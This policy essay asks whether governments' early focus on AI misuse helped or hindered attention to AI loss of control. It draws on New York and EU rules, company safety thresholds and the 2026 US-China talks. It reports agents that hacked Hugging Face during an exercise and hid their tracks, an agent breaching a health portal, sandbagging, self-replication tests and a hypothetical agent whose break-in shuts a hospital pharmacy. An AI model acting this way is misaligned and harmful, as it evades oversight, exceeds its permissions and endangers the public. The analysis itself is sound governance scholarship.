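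Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it. The amendment became law on 27 March 2026 and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that it replaced "critical harm" with California's "catastrophic risk", and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* confirms that the two states now use the same definition. New York law thus came to treat evading control as a separate cause of catastrophe mainly because the state wanted to match California. The amendment's findings refer only to "catastrophic risks", without California's references to malicious use and loss of control (New York State Senate, 2026). New York does require faster reports than California,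 within 72 hours.

Both laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. California's legislators concede in their law's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may later pose catastrophic risks, which may then require further laws. Their worry about models behind the frontier is the same as Toner's about fixed capabilities.

### The European code

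The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) models to assess and reduce "systemic risk". The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) describes how they can do so. Independent experts led the drafting, and they explain in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* that the code is voluntary. Companies that don't sign it must show in another way that they comply with the act.

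According to a summary by CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, signatories to the code must always assess four risks: CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. If they find a risk unacceptable, they must reduce it and reassess it until it is acceptable. The code describes loss of control as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and names possible causes such as deception, self-replication and a model's resistance to having its goals changed.

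This definition doesn't require any deaths, a minimum amount of damage or a human attacker. For CBRN risks, the code covers accidents as well as attacks. Its definition of an insider threat includes AI models as well as disgruntled employees, and a company must report the escape of model weights within five days, whether someone stole them or the model copied itself out. Evaluators must also try to reduce the chance that a model deliberately performs badly in tests.

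Of these texts, the European code goes furthest in treating loss of control as a separate danger with its own duties. Checking that companies have met those duties is harder than writing them, because companies set their own criteria for acceptable risk, and methods for measuring a model's tendency to resist control are much less settled than methods for measuring its knowledge of viruses.

The texts also define loss of control differently. A system that evades its operators for an afternoon before they shut it down could fall under the European definition, depending on the details. In California it would not be a catastrophic risk unless it threatened mass casualties or a billion dollars of damage, and Bengio and colleagues would not call it a loss of control at all. In a report for Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests AI systems for deception, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues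 (2025) complain that legislators have to act without a shared understanding of the term. They propose grading events by severity and persistence, from a minor deviation to a permanent loss of control. They also cite a federal bill on the subject, the AI Risk Evaluation Act. Its sponsors, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, heard Dario Amodei's warning about biology in the Senate in 2023.

### Company thresholds

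The state laws and the EU code leave companies to set the thresholds at which a model becomes dangerous. Companies have written clearer thresholds for misuse than for autonomy.

OpenAI's framework of April 2025 tracks biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High level in biology and chemistry if it can help someone with a basic technical background make a known biological or chemical threat. Testers can at least approximate that with volunteers or experts. A model reaches the High level in self-improvement if its effect, compared with 2024, is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. That would be hard to test. The Critical level for self-improvement is easier to measure, but only after the fact, since one of its signs is a full generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for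 several months.

OpenAI sets no thresholds for abilities closer to loss of control, such as long-range autonomy, self-replication, undermining safeguards and deliberate underperformance in tests. It studies these as "research categories". The first version of its framework, in December 2023, had tracked "model autonomy" beside CBRN and cybersecurity. OpenAI explained that it would track a risk only if it met several conditions, including that the risk could be measured. This rule is sensible for a testing programme, but it gives lower priority to the least understood dangers.

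Anthropic's policy showed a similar contrast when the company released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, though it rewrote the policy in February 2026. A model reached the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use them. It reached the threshold for AI research if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The weapons threshold called for a working defence and led to stricter filters and security. For the research threshold, the company also promised a written case that it had identified the most pressing risks of misalignment and dealt with them.

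Google DeepMind has gone furthest in setting levels for a model's own behaviour. Its 2025 framework included levels for "instrumental reasoning", at which a model understands its situation and can hide its reasoning well enough that Google could no longer rule out that it would undermine human control. The company described this part of the framework as exploratory, and its levels for help with CBRN weapons and cyberattacks were more developed.

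All the levels that companies have announced reaching concern CBRN or cyber abilities. OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as High in biology in July 2025, as a precaution, and Astra became Critical in cybersecurity in September 2026. Anthropic applied its stricter CBRN protections to Opus 4 because it could not rule out that they were needed. Google has reported models that reached its early-warning marks for CBRN and cyber help. No company is known to have announced that a model crossed its threshold for automating AI research. That could mean that hacking and biology abilities advanced faster than autonomous research, that companies find it easier to avoid a conclusion when the threshold is vague, or both.

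Cyber misuse and loss of control overlap. One way a model can reach OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity is by being able to attack well-protected systems without human help. A model that can do this for a criminal can also do it unprompted, so some of the protections OpenAI built for a cyber threshold, such as isolating the model and monitoring its actions, protect against both dangers.

### From safety institutes to security institutes

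Britain set up its AI Safety Institute around the time of the Bletchley summit. On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute at the Munich Security Conference. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. It would run a new criminal misuse team jointly with the Home Office and would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

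Loss of control lost less ground at the institute than the announcement and the change of name from "safety" to "security" suggested. In April 2025 the institute published RepliBench, a set of tests of the skills a model would need to copy itself and keep running without permission. In July it launched the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million, with foreign and company partners, for research into keeping AI systems under human direction. In December it reported that success rates in its self-replication tests had risen from about 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. These tests break the task into simplified pieces, and success in them does not show that a model would try to escape or could do so undetected. The institute still tests for both misuse and loss of control, and the subjects it clearly gave up were bias and free speech.

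The American change went further. On 3 June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and said that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The centre was to make voluntary agreements with companies, evaluate foreign AI systems and oppose burdensome regulation abroad, among other tasks. Its evaluations were to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The 2024 memorandum had given its predecessor the same three subjects plus system autonomy. The new list isn't exhaustive, but it leaves out system autonomy, the subject closest to loss of control, and the word "demonstrable" favours dangers that testers already know how to show.

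American policy still included work on control. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed a research programme on AI interpretability (working out why a model behaves as it does), control and robustness, led by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA in collaboration with CAISI. In January 2026 CAISI asked the public how to secure AI agents, systems that take actions on a user's behalf. Most of its questions concerned outsiders who hijack an agent or tamper with its training, but it also asked about agents that do damage without an attacker because they pursue the wrong objective. CAISI was now treating a loss-of-control question as a matter of computer security, which its new remit covered.

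## Did the focus on misuse help or hinder discussion of loss of control?

CAISI's question about AI agents that do damage without an attacker supports two opposite readings. Someone who thinks that misuse prepared governments for loss of control can point out that CAISI already existed and that its staff found room for the question. Someone who thinks that misuse pushed loss of control aside can reply that the question got in only as a matter of computer security. There are at least four answers to whether the focus on misuse helped:

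- Misuse was a bridge. Governments and companies tested models, guarded weights and set up institutes because of terrorists and spies, and could then use the same tools against models that act on their own.
- Misuse crowded loss of control out. Officials have little time for AI, and they spent it on the danger with a human enemy.
- Misuse cost credibility. Some advocates argued from bioterrorism while fearing an AI takeover more, and their listeners noticed.
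- Misuse mattered little. AI systems began to misbehave in public, and governments reacted to that.

More than one of these can be true, since what helped in London may have done nothing in Washington.

### The US-China talks of 2026

The talks between the United States and China are the best single case, because US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent described them several times during the year and his description changed.

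| Date in 2026 | What officials said | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| 14 May, Beijing | Bessent: best practices to keep models from non-state actors | Misuse |
| 16 to 20 September, New York | Bessent: "shared risks", and a way to notify each other of AI incidents | Both |
| 24 to 25 September, Washington | China: prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. United States: a dialogue on risks and a channel for incidents | Both |
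| 10 November, New York | Bessent: testing before release, and "human judgment firmly in command" | Mostly control |
| 20 November, after Shenzhen | Bessent: humans involved in military decisions | Human command of weapons |

In spring, the argument for talking to China drew heavily on misuse. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* cited Mythos as a reason to seek common ground on preventing AI from helping anyone get biological or chemical weapons or mount cyberattacks. Even that was contentious in Washington, where Semafor found sceptics who thought a dialogue could backfire. AsiaOne reported that Bessent said he doubted there would be any discussions if China were ahead in AI. On 19 May, China's Foreign Ministry confirmed that the two leaders had agreed to an "intergovernmental dialogue", according to Brookings' *How the US and China can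 cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026).

By September Bessent was using broader language. He spoke of "avoiding shared risks" in a statement to Curi and Caputo (*U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says*, 2026). After meeting the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York on 20 September, Bessent announced that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*, 2026). Before the summit, he listed risks that included agents behaving in uncontrolled ways as well as cyberattacks by non-state actors (Arab48, *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"*, 2026).

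Four days after the New York meeting, Xi Jinping stood beside Donald Trump at the White House and called for AI to develop "always under human control". The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) described this as the first time the two leaders had jointly addressed warnings that AI could threaten humanity. According to an article in War on the Rocks (2026), the Chinese government wrote in its account of the summit that the two countries could "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI" and that "AI must be kept under human control". The parts of the American account that the article quotes contain neither phrase. The American account announced a channel for incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with its next exchange due by November. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the dialogue is not necessarily limited to machines more capable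 than people.

In May, Bessent used the phrase "best practices" about keeping models away from non-state actors. He used it again in a speech on 10 November, saying that the two sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. Taken alone, this sequence suggests that the focus on misuse helped. The two rivals began with a danger both could discuss without embarrassment, and within six months the same officials were discussing control.

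### Why the sequence does not prove a bridge

The official announcement in May did not specify the scope of the China-US AI talks, but Chinese specialists were already naming loss of control as a risk. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, from aisafetychina, collected their views at the time. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University listed loss of control over AI agents alongside terrorist misuse and deepfakes as risks to assess together. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University included it among the few high-risk subjects that talks should cover. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, one of the country's oldest foreign-policy think tanks, warned that losing control of AI could set off nuclear, biological, financial and social crises. None of them spoke for the government, but their views make it hard to argue that China came to discuss loss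 of control by first discussing terrorist misuse.

The two governments had discussed human control in a different sense in 2024, when they agreed that people must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. War on the Rocks treats the Chinese wording of September 2026 as an echo of that statement. If so, the wording came from fear of accidental nuclear war.

In July nearly 700 agents running on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide what they had done, and Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Other developers disclosed similar incidents. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger for the new US-China channel would be an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources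 in either country, as happened in these incidents.

Pressure from the industry is another possible explanation. Heads of AI companies were calling for the United States and China to coordinate on safety, and in mid-September the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) attributed AI's place at the top of the summit agenda to concern about catastrophic risks to humanity. But the Chinese Foreign Ministry responded to the American companies' calls to slow down by warning against "fear-mongering", and the Trump administration also rejected those calls, arguing that slowing down would help China.

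Trade may be just as important an explanation, because it gave Bessent and He a reason to meet anyway. Curi and Caputo reported that the New York meetings would cover AI, trade and rare earths, and would build on earlier discussions in cities around the world. An AI channel is much easier to set up when the same two people are already meeting to discuss tariffs.

The talks would probably have looked much the same by September if nobody had mentioned non-state actors in May. That framing may still have made it easier for Bessent to present any AI talks with Beijing to sceptics at home, but this is a smaller contribution than teaching officials to worry about loss of control.

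### What officials meant by human control

Officials who refer to human control are not always talking about loss of control. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Bessent said they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" in which AI plays a part, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That agreement limits what commanders may delegate. A general could accept it even if he believed that AI systems always do exactly as they are told, because he might worry that a machine would follow a bad order too fast.

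Xi's phrase can also be read differently. War on the Rocks notes that Chinese leaders see AI as a risk to the regime and the party as well as to international security. For them, keeping AI under human control may partly mean keeping it under the control of the Chinese state, which would do little to reassure someone worried about the abuse of such power.

September's incident channel is better evidence that governments had begun to take loss of control seriously, because the risks officials discussed beforehand included agents attacking without being told to. The channel is still a modest step, since the White House did not say who would run it or which incidents would count. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), of the Institute for Security and Technology, note in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. On 19 November Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders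 that AI had "some bad elements" but that his government opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump hails 'super intelligence' while calls for caution at APEC summit*. Xi called for cooperation on safety at the same meeting, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

### Tools that served both dangers

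The argument that attention to misuse helped bring attention to loss of control is stronger for tools than for diplomacy. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models for both misuse and loss of control. The Institute for Security and Technology, which works on ransomware and nuclear command systems, now also has a programme on self-improving AI and lists loss of control among its subjects.

Tools developed against misuse vary in how much they help with loss of control. Uplift trials don't measure what a model would do unasked, and refusal training protects against misuse by users, not harmful actions the model takes on its own. Security for model weights is only partly useful. RAND's five security levels are designed to stop thieves, but a model running on the company's servers already has inside access, rather like the disloyal employee at the third level. Limits on outgoing data help against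 both theft and a model that tries to copy itself, while background checks on staff help only against theft.

Work on cybersecurity carries over best to loss of control, because the ability to break into a network is dangerous whether a person or an AI decides to use it. This also makes testing for that ability hazardous. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in an evaluation of their hacking skill. Companies run such evaluations largely because they fear that criminals or spies will misuse their models. The best-known example of loss of control therefore arose from work on misuse, which counts against treating that work and the main events as rival explanations for why the security community came to take AI risk seriously.

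### Did misuse crowd loss of control out?

The suspicion that the focus on misuse hindered discussion of loss of control is most plausible for American federal policy. The 2023 executive order included evasion of human control in its definition of a dangerous model, but the tests under Trump's 2026 order cover only hacking. Those tests are classified, and they take up the time of people who could be testing for something else. At Munich, NTI took fourteen senior people through a simulated engineered pandemic, and none of them discussed a model that disobeys.

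But crowding out is the explanation only if misuse displaced loss of control, rather than merely surviving when it was dropped. The Trump administration was hostile to AI regulation, but it kept the parts of Biden's policy that concerned weapons and hackers. If misuse merely survived, it was the part of AI safety that a sceptical government would still accept, and without it the government might have kept no testing office at all. I know of no sign that an official dropped loss of control because bioterrorism had used up the budget.

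Bessent's description changed within four months, which also counts against the strong claim that the focus on misuse shut out discussion of loss of control. If it had, the subject would have been harder to bring back.

The focus on misuse may still have delayed preparation for loss of control. Triolo told VOA that before the channel can work, both governments need domestic systems that require the major companies to report serious incidents, and must then agree on a threshold for telling each other. He thought the work would need dedicated technical staff. California had a reporting law, but neither the American nor the Chinese government had settled these questions when the agents attacked in July. They might have if officials had been thinking about loss of control since 2023. Nobody has established whether officials neglected it because they were busy with misuse or because few people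 in government believed in it.

### The fig leaf

Toner also treats the suspicion that some advocates use misuse to cover a fear of takeover as an argument about credibility. The people she had pressed expected progress to be so fast that controls would matter only briefly. Their actual goals were fairly modest, such as delaying the open release of new abilities by a year or two, stopping China from stealing American models, and giving defenders time to prepare.

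Their listeners took the misuse argument at face value. Keeping dangerous models from terrorists forever would require permanent control of a technology that gets cheaper every year. Someone who judges that proposal as an answer to terrorism may decide its supporters are foolish or hiding something. Some people in the AI safety movement have argued for permanent mass surveillance, which makes this misunderstanding more likely. Toner thinks advocates who use misuse as a "fig leaf" sound much less credible than they would if they argued for what they meant.

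This account explains well how the harm could happen, but its evidence that the harm did happen is one well-connected person's conversations. Some people do seem to have distrusted safety arguments. Politico's reporting in 2023 suggested that donors worried about distant risks were steering Washington, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. But Lutnick's suspicion was about censorship, not AI takeover.

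Toner's remedy, candour, was tried in September 2026, when heads of AI companies openly asked for a slower pace. The Chinese government called this fear-mongering. The US administration refused because of the race with China, a reason that had little to do with credibility. The refusal does not show that candour would have failed earlier with a different government. In the 2023 Senate hearing, witnesses who talked openly about losing control of machines met with interest rather than ridicule.

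Toner also exempts the best-known case, *Superintelligence Strategy*, from her criticism. She writes that it was so explicit about using indefinite nonproliferation to prevent misuse that Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors seemed to mean it. The paper also discusses loss of control, so its treatment of terrorism can't be called a cover for an unstated fear.

### Alexandr Wang and MI5

One of those co-authors, Alexandr Wang, became chief AI officer at Meta. On 22 November 2026 he published an essay on X called "Superintelligence is arriving". According to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*, he found it "hard to imagine" people keeping control over AI that improves itself without limits, or over systems a thousand times more capable than humans. He rejected as "lazy" the idea that superintelligence is inevitable and that the only question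 is how to build it safely, and he opposed any "handover" of society to AI.

Alexandr Wang's 2025 strategy already covered loss of control, but his later essay emphasized it more, relative to terrorism. Misuse does not seem to have caused this shift. NDTV's *Meta AI Chief Alexandr Wang Warns Of 'Superintelligence'* (2026) reported that he wrote the essay after an Anthropic employee claimed to have solved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, with a chatbot. He discussed biology and weapons research as fields that self-improving models would speed up. He also praised Meta's safety record, including its delay of a model called Muse, so the essay also promoted his employer.

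Britain's domestic intelligence agency, MI5, is a more awkward case, because its public warnings came in the opposite order from the usual one. One would expect its chief to come to AI through the terrorists and foreign spies MI5 deals with, and Ken McCallum did mention them in his annual speech in October 2025. But he also said that MI5 had to think about "non-human, autonomous AI systems which may evade human oversight and control". He added that he was not forecasting the plot of a Hollywood film and that AI might never "mean" us harm, but that it would be reckless to ignore its potential to cause harm.

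That last point drops intent from the analyst's formula, since McCallum was saying that MI5 should prepare for a system with no harmful intent. He said this nine months before the attack on Hugging Face, which suggests that events alone did not lead the security community to take loss of control seriously. In October 2026, after that attack and others had become public, the MI5 chief's warning was about biological weapons.

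Two speeches are too few to show a trend. An annual speech can cover only a few subjects, and the agency may simply have wanted to cover a different one. McCallum also named the AI Security Institute among the bodies that should be thinking about the problem. This gives some support to the idea that the focus on misuse helped discussion of loss of control, because the institute owes its place in the security world partly to its work on weapons and crime. The two speeches do at least rule out the simplest story, in which security officials first take misuse seriously, then see an accident, and then take loss of control seriously.

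### Agents that fit neither category

The Federation of American Scientists asked whether the relevant actor is a person, a person working with AI, or the AI system. For much of the period since 2023, this was easy to answer. A beginner who asks a chatbot about viruses, for example, is a person using a tool. Agents make the question harder because the answer can change between stages of a single episode.

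Suppose a fraudster tells an agent to collect money from a list of companies. The agent works out that a hospital's supplier holds useful payment records and breaks into the supplier, which shuts down the hospital's pharmacy. The fraud is misuse, but nobody wanted the pharmacy to close, and the fraudster might have forbidden it if asked. Whether the closure counts as loss of control depends on whether "the people responsible" for the system are the fraudster, who gave the order, or the company that built the model and had forbidden fraud. In Anthropic's 2025 espionage case, by contrast, the actor was plainly a person working with AI. At Hugging Face, people had set up the test and the agents chose the target.

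The distinction between misuse and loss of control matters because they need different remedies. Police can arrest a fraudster and governments can threaten a hostile state, but neither measure works on a model, which someone has to isolate or switch off.

The victim of an AI cyberattack may be unable to tell misuse from loss of control for hours or days. An American power company that finds Chinese-made agents in its network cannot tell at once whether they come from an attack by the Chinese state, a gang that downloaded a Chinese model, or a test in Beijing that went wrong. Xiao Qian, also of Tsinghua, warned in May that governments could misread a malfunctioning AI system as a deliberate attack. This is the best reason for the incident channel, and it holds even if the two governments disagree about which danger is worse. One government could use the channel to tell the other that it caused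 an incident by accident, which is useful because the other side does not yet know what it is facing.

Security officials know this problem from the Cold War. War on the Rocks compares the channel to that period's confidence-building measures, which were voluntary steps to prevent a war by misunderstanding. After the Cuban missile crisis, Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963. They agreed on rules for encounters between their ships in 1972 and opened centres for reducing nuclear risk under a 1987 agreement. In 2013 they extended the work of those centres to cyber crises, and in October 2016 President Obama used the hotline to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the American election. These arrangements came from a fear of accidents between states and owe little to the fear of mass-casualty terrorism. If an earlier fear led arms-control specialists to consider loss of control,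 it is at least as likely to have been the fear of accidental war as the fear of attacks like Aum Shinrikyo's.

The comparison is imperfect because a ship's captain can tell his admiral that he has hit something, while a company may not know for days what its agents have done. The agents at Hugging Face also tried to hide what they had done.

The focus on misuse may also leave security officials prepared mainly for loss of control that resembles a hack. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that the channel would probably concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that shuts a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. Her first category could include a model that quietly performs badly in safety tests or distorts the research it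 is helping with. Chan's description probably would not, and neither behaviour would set off an alarm at a power company.

### What one would have to measure

These cases were chosen because they are well documented and point in different directions, so counting them would settle nothing. A better test would follow individual analysts over time. One could take everything on AI published since 2018 by a fixed set of outlets, say RAND, CNAS, the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* and *Arms Control Today*, and record when each writer first discussed misuse and when, if ever, the same writer first discussed loss of control. The four answers predict different patterns:

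| Answer | What early writers on misuse would have done |
|---|---|
| Bridge | Taken up loss of control sooner than similar colleagues, including before July 2026 |
| Crowding out | Taken it up later than similar colleagues, or not at all |
| Lost credibility | Taken it up as readily as anyone, but persuaded fewer readers |
| Events | Taken it up when everyone else did, soon after July 2026 |

People would have to read the articles, because a search for the word "control" would also return articles on arms control, export control, and nuclear command and control. A more serious weakness of the comparison is that analysts who wrote early about AI and bioterrorism were probably already more worried about AI than their colleagues, so they would tend to write about loss of control sooner even if studying misuse had not influenced them.

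Researchers could get round this with an experiment that randomly assigns security professionals to three groups. The first would read a memo on loss of control, the second would read a memo on misuse and then the same memo on loss of control, and the third would read both memos with a note that the writers had always worried more about takeover. If the second group took loss of control more seriously than the first, that would support the bridge explanation, and if it took loss of control less seriously, that would support crowding out. If the third group took loss of control less seriously than the second, that would support Toner's fig leaf explanation.

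The experiment would need about 350 people in each group, or more than 1,000 in all, to have a good chance of detecting a difference between, say, 30% and 40% of readers rating the risk as serious. Busy people with security clearances are hard to recruit in those numbers. The experiment would also measure opinion only after the summer of 2026. To learn what the July attack changed, researchers would need answers that analysts gave before it, and would have to ask the same people the same questions now.
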